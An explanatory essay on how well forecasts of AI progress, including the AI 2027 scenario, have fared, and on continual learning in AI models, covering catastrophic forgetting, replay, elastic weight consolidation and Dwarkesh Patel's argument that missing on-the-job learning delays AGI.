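The AI Futures Project has graded its scenario twice by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are taking twice as long.

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at about a third of the scenario's pace.

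The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%. The project averaged its results by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would have counted for too much in a plain average. The plain average was 75%.

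The project estimated new dates by assuming that the rest of the scenario would also unfold at 0.65 times the predicted pace. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

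In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the increase may come from a change of method, because the project dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The scenario also wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, an error that the pace estimate doesn't measure.

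These percentages are less exact than they look. The pace for time horizons in 2025 was 104% measured against a corrected forecast, but 66% against the one originally published, which contained an error. The pace for the team's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was only 17%. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors attributed this mostly to the team having lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story. The grades are still useful because the team wrote down numbers in advance and has published its misses, but a different team could reasonably have reached a different total.

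### Predictions that were too fast, and some that held

Company leaders have tended to err in the other direction. Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and suggests that whatever they expected within six months took six to 18 months. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks the most prominent public predictions, grades them more harshly. By August it had reached a verdict on five and marked four wrong, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The verdict on Altman is debatable, since the AI Futures Project thought coding agents had begun to work somewhat like employees by then. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't establish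 how accurate leaders are in general.

AI researchers may also have been too optimistic about how soon machines could do people's jobs. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of all the tasks people are paid for, and that this would rise to 40% within five years and 60% within ten. No one has measured the share machines could do in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, but 40% of all paid work, including physical work, seems too high.

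Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on employment and GDP by now, and Todd, who agreed with them in 2025, says they were right. But Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that employers have hired fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI. They also cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the AI boom produced roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came largely from investment in AI, such as spending on computers and software, so it doesn't show that AI had made other businesses much more productive.

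### Whether past errors mean that AGI is closer

Many people who read this record conclude that AGI will come sooner than the broad surveys suggest. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks.
2. They have not yet corrected for this.
3. Their AGI dates depend on how quickly they expect benchmark scores to rise.
4. The abilities that AI still lacks will improve about as quickly as the ones that benchmarks measure.

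The broad panels clearly underestimated benchmark progress. The argument is much weaker against the AI Futures Project, whose scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, or against the people who forecast FrontierMath scores accurately in 2025.

The panels do not seem to have fully corrected their earlier errors. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to repeat a forecast of AI's importance by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among experts who answered both times, the average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The experts' time-horizon forecasts from the same survey also looked low almost immediately. Todd, by contrast, says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025, so moving his current forecasts earlier because of those mistakes would correct for them twice.

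Forecasters differ in how much they base their AGI dates on benchmarks. Someone who puts AGI in 2050 because they expected slow progress on benchmarks should now choose an earlier date. The founders of Mechanize, who rely less on benchmarks, have less reason to change their forecast.

The claim about missing abilities is the hardest to defend. Benchmarks usually consist of separate tasks whose answers a program can check, and companies can train models on similar tasks. FrontierMath doesn't require a model to remember one problem when it answers the next, so the 94% doesn't show whether it can learn a job. Naam argues that benchmarks tend towards tidy tasks because the answers must be scored mechanically. Wiblin quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines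 predicted.

Revenue is the best evidence against Patel's view, because customers pay for usefulness and forecasters underestimated revenue by about as much as they underestimated many test scores. But a company can make a lot of money from software that helps people with parts of their work without being able to replace any of them. If AI were very useful but lacked something important, we would expect strong sales and small effects on employment.

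Forecasts of test scores can also be checked within a year or two, and extending a recent trend often works well over so short a period. An AGI date decades away depends on things that can't be inferred from a short trend with much confidence, such as how much computing power AGI needs. In 2020 Cotra tried to estimate this by comparing AI training with the human brain, among other anchors, and her forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her premises held up and that her date now looks about 20 years too late. However, it looks late only compared with other people's current forecasts, since AGI has not arrived. For the same reason, the only AGI forecasts that can have failed so far are those whose dates have passed, like Musk's, and their failure doesn't show whether 2032 is a better guess than 2050.

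Even if all four premises were true, it would be hard to know how far to move a forecast date. Experts expected AI to take about five times as long as it did to score 75% on FrontierMath. If their median forecast of 24 years until AGI were too long by the same factor, AGI would arrive in about five years, around 2031. But adjusting the dates in *AI 2027* to the pace at which its predictions have come true would make them later. The record is a good reason to prefer the forecasts of people who follow AI closely for next year's test scores, but only a weak reason to prefer their dates for AGI.

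People with short timelines reply that language models have often acquired abilities that critics said they could not. A well-documented case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which ran in August and September 2025. Experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, six of them then unsolved. Todd's estimate was 7%. Many people with low forecasts argued that the models of the time could not do such creative work, and several said it would take entirely new architectures. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 had forecast a comparable achievement for about 2054.

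In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Full verification could take years, but Todd reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Anyone who now says that AI can't do something without a new architecture should therefore be less sure than the critics were in 2025.

But a list of obstacles AI has overcome leaves out the ones that remain. For example, the gains from training on mathematics and code mostly didn't carry over to messy tasks in 2025. The panellists who were right about mathematics had often based their forecasts on the fact that a computer or a mathematician can check a proof. A new accountant may not find out for months whether she has understood a client, so AI developers have much less feedback to train on if they want a model to learn as she does.

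## What continual learning is and why models forget

The accountant's improvement over those months is an example of continual learning. She learns from experience on the job, retains what she learns, and keeps the abilities she arrived with. An AI system would have to meet three conditions to do the same. It has to improve through experience in use, after the developer has released it. The improvement has to last beyond the session in which the system acquired it. And the system has to keep its earlier abilities, so that getting to know one client doesn't make it worse at bookkeeping in general.

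Researchers often use the term more narrowly. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) uses it to mean learning one task after another while keeping the skills from earlier tasks. A network could do that in a laboratory, on tasks its developers had prepared, and still learn nothing from its users after release. People who argue about AGI dates usually mean learning on the job, so the source of the experience matters to them.

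None of the three conditions refers to a model's weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, treats learning as a change in those weights, which would exclude written notes. For forecasting, it makes more sense to judge by results, because employers care whether a system gets better at its work and have little reason to care where it stores the improvement.

### How it differs from other ways of adapting

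In-context learning means that a model adapts to material in the current session while its weights stay unchanged. For example, a user can paste in ten of a firm's old reports and get an eleventh in the same style. OpenAI first demonstrated this ability with GPT-3 in 2020, and it has since become very powerful. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing and scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with extra software from OpenAI that improved its memory. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an opinion piece from the consultancy Forrester, counts this as self-learning but adds that "the learning dies with the run".

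Saved notes can outlast the session. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a program searches a database and adds what it finds to the model's input. Anthropic's Claude can seem to remember a user because it consults stored information from earlier chats, as Transformer explains. Any improvement then depends on whether the system saved the right information, retrieves it and interprets it correctly.

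Periodic fine-tuning does change the weights, so its effects last. But the training data often don't come from the model's own work, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its earlier abilities.

| Method | Comes from experience in use | Lasts | Earlier abilities survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Saved notes and retrieval | Yes | Yes, if the system finds the right note | Yes |
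| Periodic fine-tuning | Only if the data come from use | Yes | Only if the developer prevents forgetting |

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves from each example or attempt. The accountant may need only one complaint to learn that a client wants its figures in euros. A model that needed a thousand complaints could still be learning continually, but it would be useless in a job where it received only three. A model can also learn very quickly within a session and keep none of what it learned afterward.

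### Three hard cases

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, keeps a notebook. In March it converts a client's invoices at the wrong exchange rate. The client complains, and the agent writes down that this client uses month-end rates. In April it reads the note and converts the invoices correctly. That counts as continual learning because the improvement came from use, lasted, and didn't make the agent worse at anything else.

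But this improvement is narrow. The essay *Continual Learning* distinguishes storing experiences from learning from them, which includes applying them to different tasks. The agent's employer could test whether it has become a better accountant by comparing its work on the first day and after a year, using clients that the notebook doesn't mention. Facts about old clients will make no difference, but if the notes include general lessons that help with new clients, the agent has learned in the full sense, even though its weights never changed.

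Some lessons are hard to write down. An experienced accountant may notice that a set of accounts looks wrong before she can explain why, and she couldn't pass that skill on in a memo. An agent's notes also accumulate. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that giving a model ever more text to read is expensive, can overload its attention and won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. The agent therefore has to choose which notes to read, and it may leave out the one it needs.

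A model also meets the three conditions if its developer retrains it every week on its users' work and checks for lost abilities. It might repeat Monday's mistake until the weekend, but the definition sets no minimum speed. It is less clear who is doing the learning. If engineers choose the examples each week, write the tests and repair whatever broke, then the company and its model are learning together, and the improvement would stop if the engineers left. Training on everyone's pooled work might also make the model better at accountancy in general without teaching it the habits of one small client, whose work is a tiny share of the data. Ordinary new releases are even further from learning on the job, because they come months apart and companies train them mostly on other material.

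Transformer compares current models with Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. If the agent and its notebook together can learn, so can Leonard and his tattoos, although Leonard himself retains nothing new. He can look up a name or an address, but he couldn't learn Hungarian from a note saying that he had studied it the day before. If he reread all his lessons every morning instead, he would soon have no time left for new ones.

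### Catastrophic forgetting

Updating a model's weights during use would let it keep what it learned in a session but could do more harm than good, so companies have good reasons to keep the weights fixed. One risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. Transformer warns that if models learned from every chat, well-meaning users would probably make them forget their original training, and malicious users could easily teach them to be racist.

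Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the effect in 1989 by teaching a small network the 17 sums that involve adding one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it had mastered them, they trained it on the sums that involve adding two. Correct answers to the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training and to 1% after five more, according to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). After 15 rounds, the network got none right. People forget much more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and their memory of the old pairs faded slowly.

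Neural networks forget because they store everything they learn in the same weights. Sharing weights lets a network apply what it learned from one example to others, but a change made for one task can make it worse at another. A lookup table avoids this problem by keeping each fact in its own slot, but it can't answer a question that isn't already in the table.

A network with two weights, w1 and w2, is enough to show how the damage happens. A task's loss measures the network's error on that task, and zero means no error. Suppose task A has the loss (w1 − 1)², which is zero when w1 is 1, whatever the value of w2. Task B has the loss (w1 + w2)², which is zero when the two weights add up to zero. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

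1. The weights start at (0, 0). Training on A raises w1 to 1 and leaves w2 alone, so the weights reach (1, 0) and A's loss is 0.
2. Training then switches to B, whose loss at (1, 0) is 1. This loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so each step lowers both weights by the same amount.
3. Training stops when the sum reaches zero, at (0.5, −0.5). B's loss is now 0, but A's loss has risen from 0 to 0.25.

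The weights (1, −1) solve both tasks, so the forgetting was avoidable. Gradient descent didn't reach them because B's loss contains no information about A. It moved the weights to the nearest point that solved B, which changed a weight that A depended on.

Forgetting may be less complete than it looks. French reports that networks could often relearn old material very quickly after seeming to lose all of it, although later researchers found cases of more severe loss.

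It is also unclear how far the early experiments apply to today's much larger models. Transformer writes that catastrophic forgetting is just as inevitable in modern language models and may be worse in larger ones. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a research overview, says that deep networks have almost no ability to learn continually. But French describes a more encouraging older result, in which networks first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain kept what they knew when they learned more from that domain, probably because the new examples resembled the old ones. Since pretraining covers so much human writing, we might expect a small update on familiar material to do little harm, and training on something very different to do more.

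### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

Replay, or rehearsal, mixes old examples into the new training data. Anthony Robins studied it in a 1995 paper that also proposed pseudorehearsal, which replaces the old examples with random inputs and the network's own responses to them, so there is no need to store the originals.

In the two-weight case, replay means reducing the sum of the two losses, (w1 − 1)² + (w1 + w2)², starting from (1, 0). At first w1 falls, as before. But once w1 is below 1, A's loss is above zero, and reducing it means raising w1. If each step is a tenth of the gradient, w1 drops to about 0.70 and then climbs back towards 1 while w2 keeps falling. The weights end up at (1, −1), the only point where both losses are zero. Training on A and B in turns also leads to this point, and the error in w1 after each round on B is half what it was after the previous one.

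Rehearsal requires the number of stored examples to grow with the number of tasks, according to Kirkpatrick and colleagues. If a model learned from its users' work, clients also might not allow a company to keep their confidential records for years of rehearsal.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation instead, which doesn't need the old examples during the new training. It penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. While the network learns task B, it minimises

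L = L_B + Σ (λ/2) F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

Here L_B is the loss on B, w_i* is the value of weight i after training on A, and λ sets how much preserving performance on A matters compared with learning B. F_i estimates how important weight i is to A. It comes from the Fisher information, which equals the second derivative of the loss close to a solution. This derivative measures how sharply the loss rises when the weight changes.

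For task A, the second derivative is 2 for w1 and 0 for w2. With λ = 1, the penalty is therefore (w1 − 1)², which is A's loss. Training with this penalty is the same as training with replay here, so it also reaches (1, −1). The match is exact only because A's loss is quadratic. In a real network the penalty is an approximation, and it becomes less reliable as the weights move further from their old values.

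The penalty must apply to the right weights. If it treated both weights equally, as (w1 − 1)² + w2², training would stop at (2/3, −1/3), with both tasks partly wrong, because solving B requires a large change in w2 and the penalty would limit that change without benefiting A.

| Training on B after A | Final weights | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| B with replay of A | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
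| B with a penalty on changing w1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| B with equal penalties on both weights | (2/3, −1/3) | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were shuffled differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old shuffles. With equal penalties, it remembered them much better but couldn't learn the new ones properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned a series of shuffles with only a modest rise in errors. They then trained a system on ten Atari games in sequence, where reaching human level at all ten would score 10. With ordinary training, the total never rose above 1 because the system forgot each game as it learned the next. With elastic weight consolidation, it could play several.

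These tasks were much tidier than a job. Each game had a clear beginning and end, the system had an extra component to recognise which game it was playing, and it started protecting a game only after 20 million frames of experience. An accountant's work doesn't come in labelled tasks, and she can't practise on one client for millions of attempts.

In a replication on small image benchmarks, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found that the method greatly reduced forgetting but made the network slightly worse at learning new tasks. Some trade-off seems hard to avoid, because a learner has to respond to new material without letting it disrupt too much of what it has already learned. French (1997) called this problem the "sensitivity–stability" dilemma in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*.

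Demis Hassabis co-wrote the 2016 paper on elastic weight consolidation, which described the lack of algorithms for continual learning as a key barrier to AGI. More than nine years later, after researchers had tried many newer methods, he still listed the problem as unsolved.

### The comparison with the brain

Replay plays a similar role in a well-known theory of human memory. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly suggested that people avoid catastrophic forgetting because the brain has two memory systems that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, in patterns of neurons that overlap little with older ones. The neocortex learns slowly, by small changes, as the brain replays the new experience among many others. A language model has rough equivalents of both. Its context window and saved notes take in new information immediately,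 and its weights hold what it learned slowly during training. But in normal use, nothing moves from the context window or notes into the weights.

Elastic weight consolidation borrows from research on individual connections between neurons. When a mouse learns a skill, some of these connections grow stronger and parts of them enlarge. These parts stay enlarged for months while the mouse learns other things. If researchers selectively erase them, the mouse loses the skill. Kirkpatrick and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain protects important connections from later change.

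The comparison with the brain is useful for generating ideas, but it can't settle which mechanism a machine needs. The two theories describe different mechanisms, and the brain may well use both. Having two memory systems may not be enough to prevent forgetting, either. Rats have both a hippocampus and a neocortex, yet French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again, and were no quicker to learn the 40-second delay the second time. It was as if the training in between had wiped it out. When rats learned the two delays together, they could later switch between them quickly, as we would expect from a network trained with replay.

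Computers also allow methods that brains don't. A company can keep exact copies of old training examples. It can also save a model's weights before an update and restore them if the update goes wrong. The brain shows that continual learning is possible, but an AI system could achieve it in a very different way.

### How current models score on long-term memory

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score systems on ten abilities worth 10% each. One of these is long-term memory storage. Four of its ten points are for associative memory, such as connecting a face with a name, three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past events, and three are for exact recall of things like phone numbers. The tester shows the system the material, gives it 48 hours' or a week's worth of other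 experiences, and then questions it in a new session without external tools.

GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, both scored zero out of ten for memory storage, even though the total score rose from 27% to 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models in August 2026. Forrester's remark about GPT-6 Astra suggests that that model also forgets between sessions, but this is a consultant's judgement, not a score on this test.

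The zeros partly reflect a decision about whether stored notes count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and retrieval as "capability contortions", ways of using one strength to hide a weakness elsewhere. They ban external tools, with internet search as the example, but don't say whether a product's built-in store of past chats is allowed. An assistant with such a store could probably recall a phone number from last week, so a more generous tester might have given GPT-5 some points.

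A perfect score wouldn't prove that a system learns continually, either, because it could earn all ten points and be no better at accountancy after a year of practice. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses "long-term memory storage" and "continual learning" interchangeably, but eight of the ten points are for recalling or recognising something. Only two are for changed behaviour, one for following a user's preferences without a reminder and one for carrying out a procedure the user taught it earlier.

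Critics have also objected to the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions should be called generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this objection. They warn that a system with a total score of 90% but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) favors averages in which strengths can't fully make up for weaknesses, such as the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root. But a strict geometric mean of the ten abilities would be zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, hiding all the progress between them.

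Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, estimated in October 2025 that a company had a 50% chance of releasing a model with a total score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Even with full marks for the other nine abilities, such a model would need more than half the points for memory storage. His forecast therefore depends on developers making a lot of progress within a few years on the one ability for which GPT-5 scored nothing.

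## The argument that missing continual learning delays AGI

Dwarkesh Patel expected learning on the job to take longer than Khoja's forecast suggests, and he thought AI would not replace most office workers without it. Patel (2025) made this argument in June, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, after spending more than a hundred hours on small AI tools for his podcast. He wanted models to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick clips to post online and help him write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, even though a language model ought to be good at short tasks that consist entirely of language. A new employee might also start at that level, but the models did not improve from there.

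His argument has four premises:

1. Workers are valuable mainly because they improve on the job.
2. Language models do not improve on the job.
3. Prompts, summaries and purpose-built training cannot make up for this.
4. Nobody is likely to fix it within a few years.

If all four are true, AI that can do whole jobs is more than a few years away, and so is AGI.

Patel illustrates the first premise with his human editors. He writes that they became extremely good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking hard about what the audience responds to and what excites him. Nobody had to design exercises for each part of their work. A language model can also pick up his taste, but only temporarily. When he writes an essay with one, its first suggestions are bad and he rewrites them. After about four paragraphs, its suggestions become good. It loses all of this when the session ends, so its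 first suggestions for the next essay are bad again.

Patel illustrates the third premise with the saxophone. A child learns to play by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead gives each student one attempt, sends the student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. When this student fails too, the teacher improves the notes for the one after. Patel thinks no notes could be good enough for this to work. In the analogy, each new session with a language model is a new student, and the prompt is the notes.

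He gave less support for the fourth premise. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models, but noted that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier.

He gave two forecasts on which he would accept an even bet. The first was that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and send the form to the tax authority. The second was that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months, an AI video editor would know as much about his preferences and his audience as a human editor would. He also estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

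These dates are not very late. When Patel wrote, the latest AI Impacts median for HLMI was 2047, 15 years after his date for human-like learning. Kokotajlo commented that learning on the job was their only serious disagreement. He gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, after AI had begun to speed up research. Patel's version of the argument therefore implied a delay of about four years relative to one of the best-known early forecasts, and did not support a date in the 2050s.

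### How much of a worker's value comes from learning

Greenblatt agreed with much of Patel's essay but argued in a comment on it that most useful tasks had a different bottleneck. AI agents in mid-2025 couldn't match a software engineer who had three hours for a task, which is too little time for learning on the job to matter much. They failed because they were bad at working independently or got confused. He accepted that a lack of learning on the job might well be the bottleneck for Patel's podcast tasks.

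Events since then partly support Patel. METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon had reached about 12 hours by early 2026, so AI became much more useful for software work without learning on the job. But as developers fix AI's other failings, work that depends on months of familiarity will make up a growing share of what it still can't do. Patel's premise may describe the last stage before AGI better than it described 2025.

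Other critics thought Patel's job had misled him. Matt Reardon accused him of assuming that the work he knew best was harder than average to automate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), similarly thinks Patel does things that most people can't, whereas most hours of office work are routine and don't teach the worker anything subtle. Herbie Bradley replied to Reardon that most of the researchers he knew also considered continual learning a big problem on the way to AGI.

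Patel returns to the question in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that every job requires a hundred small things a day that depend on judgement and local knowledge, and that these vary between people and even from day to day. He gives examples but no measurements. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate from Claude Opus, a language model, that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, with a little less than half of that learning done on the job. Even if this guess is good, it measures the time people spend learning, not how much more useful they become.

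The word "mainly" makes the premise stronger than it has to be for a forecast of AGI. Even if learning on the job mattered for only a fifth of an accountant's tasks, a system without continual learning could still fall below the Forecasting Research Institute's 90% standard.

Patel's employment estimate does need the stronger version, and it is easier to attack. Mowshowitz thinks models stuck at their 2025 level would still have transformed the economy, because companies would gradually rebuild their work around what the models could do. An accountancy firm might keep one experienced partner who knows the clients and give most of the remaining work to AI. Many accountants would lose their jobs even though no AI had learned anything at the firm. If companies reorganised like this, more than 25% of white-collar jobs could disappear without AGI.

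### Notes and long sessions

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise if "improve" means a change in the model's weights, but people disagree about whether a model with fixed weights can get the same benefit in another way.

Mowshowitz thinks Patel gave up too early. A user can supply hundreds of thousands of words of notes at once, give the model access to millions more, and build tools that handle parts of the task. The user can also restart the model from exactly the same state as often as necessary, which no music teacher can do with a student. Mowshowitz is confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. For the essays, he suggests starting each session with Patel's past corrections, since a few paragraphs of them were enough to make the model's suggestions good. That advice is easy to follow, and Patel's own account shows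 that a model can use such examples.

The student in the saxophone comparison also starts out knowing nothing, whereas a language model has read a great deal about almost every office job. A skilled editor who joined a new channel could learn a lot from her predecessor's notes. The comparison shows that people can't learn some skills from notes, but it doesn't show how many office skills are like that.

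Patel had a better example from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces a long session with a summary when its context window fills up. After this, it would often undo an optimisation he had worked hard on with the model, because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz had run into the same problem and suggested recording the reason in a code comment. That works when someone knows in advance which reasons will matter. It is also easier in software, where most of the work is already text.

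A longer context window would reduce the need for summaries. Patel himself made this argument in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become productive, so perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its window.

A rough estimate of what that would take starts with six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which makes 2 million words. The largest context windows in January 2026 held 1 to 2 million tokens (words or fragments of words), so the text of a desk job would almost fit. But an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so 1,000 hours would take about a billion. Llama 3 70B, an older model that Patel uses as a reference, needs 320 kilobytes of memory for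 each token in its window, though newer designs need less. At that rate, one worker's words would fill more than 600 gigabytes and the video about 320 terabytes.

Storage is only part of the problem. Dario Amodei told Patel that a model may perform worse in long sessions if its developer trained it on short ones. Patel also thinks that people learn by compressing experience into a few useful intuitions rather than keeping a transcript of every day. But according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei places in-context learning somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning and doubts that the difference from human learning matters much.

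### Training a model for each job in advance

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, proposed a different substitute for continual learning, which is to train models on data about office tasks. Bricken argued on Patel's podcast that even if AI progress stalled, AI could automate these tasks within five years, because the data would be valuable and easy enough to collect. A model trained on every common accounting task wouldn't need to learn accounting on the job.

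Patel's December 2025 reply describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether each dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher called this a textbook problem and said they could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees that they could, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will have another small task next week. A company can hire her without building a training program for each task.

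Patel also noted that AI companies were paying other firms to build training environments in which AI models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argued that this effort is pointless if AI models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who moved his own timeline somewhat later because the need for so many expert examples suggested that AI models still lacked the core of human learning.

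The inference is weaker than it looks, because a training environment that improves a model this year can pay for itself even if a much better learner arrives in two years. Companies also can't be sure when that learner will arrive, so it makes sense to spend money on both. Mowshowitz says companies use this training because it works and learning on the fly doesn't yet. Teaching a skill once, before release, is also cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but not for company-specific knowledge, which he thinks most jobs depend on.

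Patel gives a stronger reply in his June 2026 essay. Training of this kind needs a task that a computer can check and that the model can repeat thousands of times from the same starting point. Coding meets both conditions. A thousand agents can each try to add the same feature to an identical copy of a program. Ordering from Amazon is easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising at its checkout. Companies can build imitation websites, and Patel expects this to solve much of the problem for computer use. But nobody can rerun an election or a lawsuit a thousand times to see which decision won it.

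Routine office work lies between these cases. Mowshowitz points out that even a tax return consists mostly of small steps that an AI can practise and check separately. Douglas and Bricken expected reliable computer-use agents, including ones that could do someone's taxes, by the end of 2026. In June, Patel still described progress on computer use as slow. If no such agents exist by the deadline, that will count against the idea that collecting data is easy, though a one-year delay would hardly prove that data collection can't work.

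### How large the shortfall is

Greenblatt rejects Patel's sharp distinction between human learning and reinforcement learning. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, either because a colleague tells them or because they judge the result themselves, and then changing what they do. An AI could train on the same kinds of feedback. It would currently learn less because models have lower sample efficiency and are worse at judging their own work, especially once training rewards them for getting a good verdict. Both gaps are a matter of degree and were narrowing. He thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet made this easy to use.

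A difference of degree can still be enormous. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as much. People also learn from sight and sound, which he estimates supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Counting these would shrink the ratio to between about 100 and 10,000. He argues that people who are born blind or deaf are just as intelligent in general, so the extra data can't explain much of the difference between people and models.

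Another objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining before we were born. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to hold the result. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, whereas the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. At two bits per letter of DNA, the genome would be even smaller, under one gigabyte. Evolution could still have found very good learning rules, which take less space to store than knowledge does.

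Larger models learn more from the same data, so perhaps sheer size would close the gap. A formula from the Chinchilla study, DeepMind's 2022 work on training at different scales, suggests that it wouldn't. It gives a model's loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28.

1. If a developer has divided its computing power between N and D as well as possible, a 1% increase in either lowers the loss by the same amount. This means that αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
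2. The term for size, A/N^α, is therefore 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the term for data.
3. An infinitely large model would reduce the term for size to zero. The term for data could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss.
4. The amount of data could therefore fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5.

Patel puts the factor at about ten, far too small to close a gap of thousands. But the formula describes one way of training on text, so it doesn't rule out a better learning method. It also doesn't measure how quickly a model learns within a session, which Patel agrees has been improving.

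Poor sample efficiency may also matter less for a machine than for a person, because a company pays for training once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions. Patel concedes that AI companies' revenue shows how valuable this can be, even when the training is extremely wasteful. Poor sample efficiency matters most where data are scarce. For example, an accountant might receive only three complaints from one client in a year.

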